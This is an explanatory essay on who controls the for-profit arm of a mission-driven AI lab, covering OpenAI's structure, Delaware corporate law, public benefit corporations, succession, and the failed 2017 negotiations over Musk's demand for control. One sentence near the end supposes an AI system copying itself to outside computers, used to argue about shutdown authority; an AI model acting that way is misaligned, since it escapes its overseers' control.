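# Who should control the for-profit arm of a mission-driven AI lab, and who takes over afterwards

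## What does it mean to control the for-profit arm of an AI lab?

Some organisations that build the most capable artificial intelligence have a public mission and also need very large sums of private money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now works through a for-profit arm, a company that can take investors' money while an organisation with a public mission controls it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also has a stated mission but has no nonprofit parent. It divides its votes among its founders, a trust and its other shareholders.

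OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that built such systems could have great power over everyone else, and the people with the deciding votes would direct that power. OpenAI's founders failed to agree in 2017 on who those people should be. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before the restructuring announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

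### Why a nonprofit would want a for-profit arm

A nonprofit can earn money, but it has no owners and cannot pay out its surplus as profit. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes its certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, OpenAI has no stock, its property is irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes, and no director or other private person may benefit from its income or assets. Such an organisation can ask for donations, but it has no shares to sell to investors or promise to researchers.

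OpenAI (2015) announced $1 billion in commitments from donors including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By early 2017 its leaders had concluded that AGI would require vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit raised far less. Replying to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a company that could raise capital and offer staff startup-style equity.

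OpenAI described the new company as "capped-profit". Each investor or employee agreed in advance to a cap on their returns, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. A cap that high has little effect unless the company becomes enormously valuable, which OpenAI expected if it succeeded.

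The control OpenAI's nonprofit had over the company did not depend on how much of it the nonprofit owned. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explained that the nonprofit owned the general partner outright, and that the general partner also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49%. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz inferred from OpenAI's tax filings that the nonprofit's own economic interest was 50% or less. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company's plans, puts that interest at about 2%, plus the right to all profits above the caps.

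OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. A notice reproduced in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

### Votes and money

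A share in a company usually carries economic rights, which are a claim on profits and value, and voting rights, which are a say in decisions. The Delaware Code, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic because they are incorporated in that state, lets a company separate these rights by giving each class of shares different powers in its charter, the founding document also called the certificate of incorporation. A common result is dual-class stock, in which one class, usually the founders', has far more votes than its economic stake would give it.

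Take an invented company, Beacon, worth $100 million and divided into 100 shares of equal value.

| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Share of value | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 5 | 10 | 5% | 59% |
| Staff | 35 | 1 | 35% | 41% |
| Outside investor | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

The founder has 50 of the 85 votes. If someone bought Beacon for $100 million, the founder would get $5 million and the investor $60 million, even though the investor had no vote in electing the directors who negotiated the price. If the investor's shares had one vote each, the founder would need more than 19 votes per share to keep a majority, because the founder has five shares and the other 95 would have one vote each.

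If Beacon were listed on Nasdaq, it would be a "controlled company", meaning one in which one person, group or other company has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board.

Now suppose Beacon issues one more share to a nonprofit. It has no claim on value but carries the sole right to elect three of Beacon's five directors, which Delaware law permits. The founder still has 59% of the general vote but can fill only two seats. Under the conflict-of-interest rules in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* chapter, both would be controlling stockholders, the founder because he or she has most of the general vote and the nonprofit because it can choose most of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar power today. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints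 every director, and it held 26% of the company's equity when the restructuring closed.

For a lab that expects to raise money repeatedly, a reserved right to board seats is also much more durable than a voting majority. If Beacon raised money by issuing 100 new one-vote shares, the founder's portion of the vote would fall from 59% to 27%, but the nonprofit would still elect three of the five directors.

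### The levers of control

The power to elect directors matters most, because the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. A majority of board seats may not carry a majority of votes, however, because a Delaware charter may give some directors more votes than others. If one of Beacon's five directors had five votes and the other four had one each, that director could outvote the rest combined.

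By default, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason, but if one class of shares elected the director, that class decides. Some companies divide their boards into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Stockholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and someone who acquires most of the votes may have to wait for two annual elections to replace most of the board. Different parties can also hold the powers to appoint and remove directors. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit alone appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit arm, but a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a limited number of them.

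The board normally chooses the chief executive. Even stockholders with 90% of the votes would have to replace the directors first, and the new directors would then have to replace the chief executive. The 2016 bylaws (internal rules) of OpenAI's nonprofit had the board elect the officers every year and allowed it to remove any of them with or without cause.

Charter changes, and a sale or merger of the whole company, generally need the approval of both the board and the stockholders. Control over the charter matters because ten-vote shares and reserved board seats exist only if the charter provides for them, so a holder who could rewrite it alone could abolish everyone else's privileges. Anyone who relies on a special share therefore needs a clause protecting it from changes aimed at it. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained such a clause for the shares held by OpenAI's nonprofit.

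A veto is narrower because it lets its holder block a particular decision but not initiate one. OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of an AI model, for instance, but that right would not let it choose what the company builds next.

All of this is formal control, the legal power to decide. Actual control is the ability to make a decision hold when staff, investors or partners oppose it. A board with every legal power may still back down if the people whose work or money the company needs threaten to go elsewhere. Fried and Reiter trace this pressure to the need to raise funds, strategic partners, founders, and employees whose pay includes shares. None of this pressure depends on having a vote. Delaware law partly accounts for this by allowing a person with only a third of the votes to count as a controlling stockholder, if they also have the power to manage the business and the combination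 works like a majority.

### Whom the directors serve

A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of someone who manages other people's affairs to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. The directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its stockholders, with the aim of making the stockholders money. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and Aprill and colleagues write that its directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes. For OpenAI's board in 2019, profit was a way to fund the mission.

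A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders, but its charter names a public benefit that it intends to produce. Delaware authorised the form in 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon. OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute assigns no weights to these and creates no duty that the public beneficiaries could enforce against a director. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

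A Delaware court first ruled directly on PBC directors' duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC needed capital, and two existing investors lent it money on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85% once the debt converted into stock. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the terms, alleging mainly that it had not properly checked what the market would offer. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors must instead balance the three interests, and dismissed the claims. It was enough that the directors were informed and disinterested and that their decision was not one that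 "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose one bidder offers $120 million for Beacon and plans to end its safety testing, while another offers $100 million and will keep the testing. If Beacon were an ordinary company and its directors had decided to sell, they would have to take the higher offer, assuming both were equally certain to go through. If Beacon were a PBC, its directors could defend either choice. If a nonprofit owned Beacon, the nonprofit's directors would have to ask whether any sale served its charitable purpose and, if so, which sale served it better. The extra $20 million would matter only for what the nonprofit could do with it.

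So the PBC form lets a board put the mission ahead of money but does little to require it, and a board that leaned towards money would have the same protection. OpenAI's for-profit arm has a stricter rule for safety and security issues, because its agreement with the California Attorney General requires its directors to consider only the mission when deciding them.

### Three kinds of succession

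When a person with power dies or leaves, up to three kinds of succession follow. The votes may pass to a new holder (succession of control), someone may have to take over as chief executive (succession in office), and if a board or trust holds the votes, someone may have to fill the empty seat on it. Usually, the charter governs the votes, the company's bylaws and board govern the choice of chief executive, and the controlling body's own rules govern its membership. A structure can therefore settle one succession and leave the others open.

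Because shares are property, if Beacon's founder dies, the five ten-vote shares go to the heirs along with 59% of the general vote, whether or not the heirs know anything about AI. A sunset clause, which ends special voting rights at a set date or event, could keep the heirs from inheriting that majority. If the founder's shares dropped to one vote each at death, the heirs would have 12.5% of the vote and the staff 87.5%.

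The clause would not help find a new chief executive. Under Delaware law, a vacant office is filled as the bylaws provide, or by the board if they contain no rule. At Beacon the board would choose, and the nonprofit's three directors have the majority on it, so the heirs might hold most of the general vote and still have little say over who runs the company. The board might also fail to find a suitable candidate, or the staff might not follow the person it chose.

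One attraction of giving the votes to a nonprofit or a trust is that it does not die, so no heir can inherit them. But somebody must choose the people who run it, and at OpenAI's nonprofit the directors do this themselves. The 2016 bylaws provided for a board of one to seven directors and made them the corporation's only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Membership could not be transferred and ended when a director left the board. OpenAI's registration form lists three directors in August 2017, Chris Clark, Musk and Altman, so any two of them could have removed the third. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since announced the appointment to its board of Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

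Fried and Reiter call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians". The standard criticism is that they will give way to investors. Fried and Reiter think they may also overreach and harm both investors and the mission, because nobody outside can replace them. Still, self-selection has one advantage over the obvious alternative of letting investors choose, because directors who owe their seats to investors have good reason to put returns first.

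An outside owner that can change a company's bylaws may be able to remove directors who have the right to choose their own successors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which independent directors had that right and could override Unilever to protect the social mission. In late 2025 a new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed the bylaws to impose a retroactive nine-year term limit, which made the chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees on the board. The former directors have challenged the changes in court. No outside owner could have changed OpenAI's 2016 bylaws this way, because only the members, who were the directors themselves, could amend them.

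## Why did OpenAI's founders fail to agree on control in 2017?

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it. The talks failed because Elon Musk wanted most of the shares, the chief executive's post and an initial majority on the board, and two of his co-founders decided at the last moment that he might never give up that control. Musk says that his stake would have shrunk quickly and that the others went back on terms they had accepted.

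The negotiators were Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (now OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist for several years). Shivon Zilis acted as Musk's go-between. Much of what they wrote became public around a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024 and that a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI selected and published many of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the court's copy of the most important thread, which differs from OpenAI's version only in a few words and in the times of the replies.

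### Agreement on a company

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. By July 2017 the cost of computing had led Sutskever and Brockman to share his doubts. On 12 July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 to 5,000 of the chips it used for experiments as soon as possible. He said that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, and that there was reason to believe less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. The next day Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more, and that he and Sutskever agreed.

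On 21 July Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and later a government project, with only question marks for a date. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, a video game, and Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event."

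The founders also agreed on the legal form. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September call in which Musk wanted something "essentially philanthropic" that could be either an ordinary corporation or a "B-corp", the founders' name for a public benefit corporation. Sutskever disliked keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company, because the company would not be bound to the mission. He preferred a new entity that would be. Musk said that sounded better, and that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also credits Musk with registering it.

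The board plan that Musk sent in September 2017 gave the nonprofit no seats, whereas today the nonprofit appoints every director of the for-profit arm. OpenAI describes a nonprofit and a for-profit side by side as "the exact structure OpenAI has today", which is true of the two entities but not of who controls them.

### Musk's terms

Brockman and Zilis discussed an early version of the terms by text on 4 September. As they understood it, Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more. Zilis added that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50–60% of the equity. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed and deserved a majority of the equity, and that he needed full control because lacking it had hurt him in the past. He also said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars.

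On 13 September, Musk emailed Sutskever a fuller plan, which OpenAI has published. Holders of common stock, the ordinary shares, would elect three directors, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The first round of investors would hold preferred stock with the right to appoint "four (not three)" directors, and Musk would have a supermajority of that stock. The fourth seat would give him control of the first board, which would otherwise be split three to three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly".

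The change would come from adding directors. Musk's rough target was a board of 12, or probably 16 if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring a director, and there would also be independent directors. However, no one could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed.

| Directors | Musk's four seats | The other founders' three seats | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
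|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 38% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 15 |

Adding one director to the seven-member board would have ended Musk's majority, since with four votes out of eight he could block a decision but not carry one. But appointing that director required six of the seven votes, so even if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all agreed on someone, they would have needed the support of three of Musk's four appointees. Two votes against could stop an appointment at any board size, so Musk could also have halted the growth at eight directors, or at 12. Any two of the other founders had the same veto, but it was of little use to them, because keeping the board at seven would have left Musk in control. The plan also set no deadline for expanding the board.

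The rule for removing directors worked similarly. On a board of 12, the eight directors whom Musk had not appointed could have outvoted his four on ordinary questions, including who should be chief executive, but they would have needed 11 votes to remove Musk from the board. The rule also protected the other founders, because Musk's four directors could not have removed one of them from a board of seven, although the common stockholders could still have replaced those founders.

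Musk didn't expect to fill his four seats straight away, and until he did, the other three could have outvoted him. But he could have filled them as soon as a vote mattered. He also thought that boards of good, smart people are reasonable and almost never split so closely that one vote decides. He considered a quarter of a 16-member board, his "min comfort level", about right. If everyone they had invited onto the board was truly against the founders, he wrote, "we should probably lose". So the large board would have been a real concession, if he had allowed it to form.

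### What would a majority of the shares have added?

The texts of 4 September include the question "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?" If separate groups of stockholders filled fixed numbers of board seats, owning 60% of the company would not have given Musk a fifth director. He would still have had the money, since a 50–60% stake would have reached the $80 billion for Mars once the company was worth between $133 billion and $160 billion.

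A majority of the shares would also have given Musk a say over the company's rules, since both directors and stockholders must normally approve charter changes and mergers. With four of the seven directors and more than half of the stockholders' votes, he could have supplied both approvals, assuming that each share had one vote and no other class of stock voted separately on the question. He could then have rewritten the plan for a larger board before it took effect. With only a minority of the shares, he would have needed other stockholders to agree.

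A third possibility came up in the same texts, which raised the question of when, if ever, the company would move to a "traditional board". This presumably meant a board elected by all the stockholders together. Under the usual voting rules, someone with more than half the votes can choose every director. Musk would then have gone from controlling 57% of the board to controlling all of it, unless new investors had reduced his stake first.

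Musk told jurors at the trial that this reduction was the intention. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that his majority interest would quickly dilute as more investors joined. This is plausible, because a holder of 60% falls below half once the company has sold other people more than 20 new shares for every 100 existing ones. If the company was worth $5 billion beforehand, it would have had to raise just over $1 billion, and OpenAI's founders expected to need far more. But a company's board normally decides when to issue shares and to whom, and Musk would have controlled the board. He could also have kept his percentage up by buying new shares himself.

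According to OpenAI, Musk also told the others that he would need to be chief executive. He would then have run the company while holding the deciding votes on its board and among its stockholders, at least at first.

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The day before, while considering their final commitment to the deal, Sutskever and Brockman had realised that they had made a mistake by keeping several concerns to themselves. They had been afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

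Brockman and Sutskever's main concern was that the structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had also said that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated being one, and they took this as a sign of how much control mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear and applied the same reasoning to Musk. They thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could create another that avoided this, though they did not describe it.

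Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk having the option of permanent control, whatever he meant to do with it at the time. They told him they really wanted to work with him, and would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to do so.

They had a smaller objection involving Musk's other company, Tesla. They expected that if OpenAI decided to buy the chip start-up Cerebras, the purchase would go through Tesla, whose duty to maximise shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission.

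Altman also drew criticism. Both he and Musk wanted to be chief executive, as ABC News noted, and Brockman and Sutskever did not understand why the title mattered so much to Altman, whose stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiation. Yet they also credited him with counterbalancing Musk, and wrote that he had held firm on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question.

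They said they had kept silent because they let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions and thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?"

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. In a second message, he said he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI's post shows all three replies at the same minute, but the court copy at Internal Tech Emails shows Altman's the next morning.

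### Could Musk have bound himself to give up control?

Economists would call the founders' difficulty a commitment problem. Someone promises to do something that will no longer be in their interest when the time comes, and nobody will be able to make them do it. Musk may have meant it when he said that his control would be temporary. But control of the company would have become more valuable as it got closer to AGI, and he would have had the votes to keep it. Brockman and Sutskever worried that he would hold on to absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary".

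The usual remedy is to put the promise in a contract or charter before the other person takes power. The founders could have written, for example, that Musk's four seats would fall to three after 18 months, or that an outsider would fill an eighth seat on a fixed date without the existing directors' consent. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the company's early days but was unwilling to sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If so, his refusal is strong evidence for the co-founders' fear, because a binding end date would have taken away only control he said he didn't want to keep. Perhaps he thought no one could choose a sensible date in advance, but Bloomberg's report gives no reason for the refusal.

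Brockman gave similar testimony. Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026) reports that he told jurors Musk had rejected proposals to limit his own authority. Brockman also described a 2017 confrontation in which Musk stormed out after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Altman and Brockman were both defendants with much to lose, but the "Honest Thoughts" email supports their main point. It was sent to Musk in September 2017, long before anyone sued, and said he had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him.

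Musk thought his co-founders already had a safeguard because they could leave, which he had told them was their greatest power. This was a serious argument in 2017. OpenAI had 55 people that July, and Sutskever had written that its progress was limited by the number of smart people trying out ideas. If Sutskever and Brockman had left and taken colleagues with them, Musk would have controlled very little.

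They answered that this would not last, because once the company was on track to AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". By then, if a researcher resigned, others could carry on with the trained systems, the hardware and the money. The deal would have weakened the threat of resigning even sooner, because it involved a non-solicit agreement, which normally stops people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues.

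Musk also had a commitment problem, because he could not take back a donation once OpenAI had spent it, while the researchers could resign at any time. He wrote in his reply that without a firm commitment from them he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". According to OpenAI, Zilis reported in early October that Musk instead wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit agreement.

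These terms would have taken away the power to leave that Musk had relied on in September. If the nonprofit's board still had the three directors it listed in August, the extra seats would also have given him three of five votes. Brockman and Sutskever considered the proposal but never agreed to it. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money, and nothing in the terms would have stopped Musk from starting a competitor.

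### Who would have inherited Musk's control?

Musk's board plan had no provision for his death. Under the plan, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could lose their seats if they left by choice or if a huge percentage of the common stockholders lost faith in them. Musk's right to appoint four directors came with the preferred stock, so whoever inherited his stock would also have inherited that right, unless the final documents changed this.

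Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that his co-founders had asked Musk, "If you have control, what happens when you die?" He called the discussion a "particularly hair-raising moment", Bloomberg reports. Altman recalled that Musk said "something like" he had not thought about it much, and then "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman told the jury that he wasn't comfortable with that.

Four months before Altman's testimony, OpenAI wrote in a post that Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI" when the founders discussed succession. The post quotes call notes and Brockman's journal at length on other points, but no notes of this conversation. The "Honest Thoughts" email doesn't mention children or heirs either, although its main subject is Musk's long-term control. Because Altman runs OpenAI, the post does not independently confirm his account and shows only that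 the account predates his testimony.

Brockman and Sutskever would be the best witnesses because, according to Altman, they asked the question. Bloomberg's report of his testimony includes no confirmation from either of them and no response from Musk. So the remark rests on Altman's memory nearly nine years later, when Musk was suing him and Musk's lawyers were attacking his honesty in the same courtroom. Altman's account may well be accurate, and its hedges make it sound more like a memory than a slogan. But it is much weaker evidence than the board plan, which we have in Musk's own words.

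Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* paraphrased the testimony as a claim that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, but in the words Bloomberg quotes, he was thinking aloud about something he had not planned. Control might have passed to his children either way, since his heirs would have received his shares by default. If Altman's account is right, the founders learned that the person asking for control of AGI had made no arrangement for who would have it after he died.

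### Did the others go back on their word?

Musk testified that his co-founders had "gone back on what they had agreed on previously". According to Bloomberg, he thought this was somewhat disingenuous and that they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible.

Musk had some reason to feel misled. His email of 13 September began with "Sounds good" and ended by praising the quality of the discussion about equity and the board. A week later, Brockman and Sutskever told him they had been hiding serious objections and conceded that "we did not speak our full truth during the negotiation". OpenAI itself says they came close to accepting his terms. But they were still considering their final commitment when they wrote, so they withdrew from a nearly completed deal rather than breaking one they had made.

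Musk also had a claim as the main funder. He testified that he gave about $38 million, and PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* dates the money to between December 2015 and May 2017. A court motion by OpenAI (2025) puts its charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million. Musk's share of that total is less than a third, but it was much larger at the time of the negotiation. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash.

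This history gave Musk a strong bargaining position but no right to equity, because a donation to a nonprofit doesn't buy shares. His better argument was about what he would contribute in the future. Altman agreed on the witness stand that Musk was proposing to put in a lot of money and that his name had a lot of value. According to The American Bazaar, Altman recalled Musk saying, "If I make one tweet about this, it's instantly worth a ton." Altman objected that the proposed split did not reflect the other founders' work, and he testified that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. The dispute was therefore partly an ordinary disagreement about how much of a start-up each founder deserved.

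Brockman's private journal is the best evidence for Musk's suspicions. On 6 November 2017, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". In the same entry, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and thought Musk could correctly say that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. He added that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

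The judge who sent the case to trial compared the line about a lie with a September email. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in the email Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Musk's lawyers also used another 2017 journal entry, in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

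OpenAI replies that the November entry was about whether to accept Musk's October terms. It says Brockman and Sutskever did not promise loyalty to the nonprofit because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then create a company without Musk's approval. It adds that Musk and his key staff knew the two preferred a for-profit. The longer extracts support part of this account. Brockman's first choice was a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure", followed by a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to do their own thing. He also wrote that Sutskever felt they morally should not push Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work.

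The journal shows that by November they wanted a for-profit company without Musk and were worried about how much of that to tell him, but it doesn't show that they lied to him in September. They still feared an AGI dictatorship. They also stood to gain a great deal from a company Musk didn't control, and the journal doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

A few weeks after the October proposal, according to OpenAI, Musk told the others it was fortunate that the for-profit had collapsed, because it could never have raised enough money. He began to argue that merging OpenAI into Tesla was the only way forward. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow exponentially.

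Joining Tesla would have solved the money problem but made the control problem worse. In September, Brockman and Sutskever had objected to buying even a chip company through Tesla because of Tesla's duty to its shareholders. Under this plan Tesla would have owned the whole lab, and they would have had no separate board to sit on. According to the journal entry of 6 November, Sutskever did not want Tesla to be their only strategy, and Brockman concluded that they would have preferred the B-corp but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. Altman was willing for Musk to pursue AI inside Tesla while OpenAI carried on separately, and he wanted Musk to stay on OpenAI's board and "not go to war".

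They tried raising money for the nonprofit first. Brockman thought they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and would eventually need $10 billion. Musk told him that figure would make donors "run to the hills", but encouraged him to try. By OpenAI's account, Musk congratulated them in mid-January 2018 on a successful round of fundraising and agreed that they should seek the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of new digital tokens to the public. By the end of the month, both he and they had turned against the coin offering.

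On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and thought that both might happen at once. OpenAI's timeline, which reproduces the email, summarises it in more absolute terms, as predicting failure "unless we merged into Tesla". Musk wrote that to expand, OpenAI would need far more donations and highly credible new directors, because the board situation was "very weak". Unless they fixed things, his involvement would drop to near zero. Brockman replied that the best future would come from expanding OpenAI, and mentioned that Altman was working on a way to raise funds without a public offering.

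Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February and told them that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only organization that could obtain that much money. His resignation from the board took effect the next day, according to OpenAI's court motion. Later that year, OpenAI decided to create the for-profit subsidiary, this time under the nonprofit's control. When Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement in March 2019, Musk asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

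## Should one person control a company that may build AGI?

Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk control that he might never hand back. Many technology founders have such control, and investors buy shares in their companies anyway. Founder control is easier to justify in a company with a public mission than in an ordinary one, because outside investors mostly want profit. But a company that may build AGI is different because AI could free its founder from needing other people's cooperation.

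### What founder control could protect

Suppose the founder of Beacon, the invented company, has 5% of its value and 59% of its votes, and wants to test a new model for six more months, which will cut the company's value by $10 million. If investors had a majority of the votes, they could elect directors who would release the model now. Because the founder has the majority instead, the founder can insist on the delay and lose only $500,000, while the other shareholders lose $9.5 million. In an ordinary company, the usual complaint about dual-class stock is that the person who decides bears little of the cost. This is an advantage in a company with a mission, because the founder can put safety first without losing much money.

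In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. A chief executive whom investors cannot fire can more easily hold to that.

However, this is a reason to keep the votes away from investors, and someone other than a founder could hold them. A nonprofit or a trust could refuse the early release just as well, and its trustees would not lose even the $500,000. The protection also weakens as the founder's stake grows. With the 50–60% of the equity that Musk reportedly wanted in 2017, a founder would bear $5–6 million of the same loss.

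A founder can also act quickly. If a lab discovered that one of its systems was copying itself to outside computers, one person with clear authority could shut it down before a board could meet. But this requires only the authority to stop a system, which a company can give its chief executive without making that person impossible to remove. Speed matters less when deciding whether to release a system, because a few days of discussion usually does little harm and a bad release may be impossible to reverse.

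Another argument for founder control is that people already know the founder but can't know who will sit on the board in ten years. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a recent survey of research on unequal voting, points to the potential value of preserving a founder's vision. A founder who has turned down money for the mission has also given real evidence of character. But the founder had less power then, and nobody has yet run a company that has built AGI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep the public safe from it.

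Finally, if one person is in control, everyone knows whom to blame. Musk used a version of this argument in 2017 to explain why he needed to be chief executive. A board of 16 can divide responsibility among so many people that nobody feels it. But knowing whom to blame is useful mainly if someone can act on it, and a founder with most of the votes can accept full responsibility for a disaster and stay in office.

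### How have stockholders done under founder control?

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class stock, compared with 18 of 261 in 2000. Across all industries, 37 of the 90 companies that went public in 2025 had it.

Ritter also measured the shares' returns over the next three years. He started from the first day's closing price, which excludes the jump that new shares often make that day. He compared each return with the whole market's and with that of an established company of similar size and with a similar ratio of accounting value to share price.

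| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Against the market (points) | Against similar companies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
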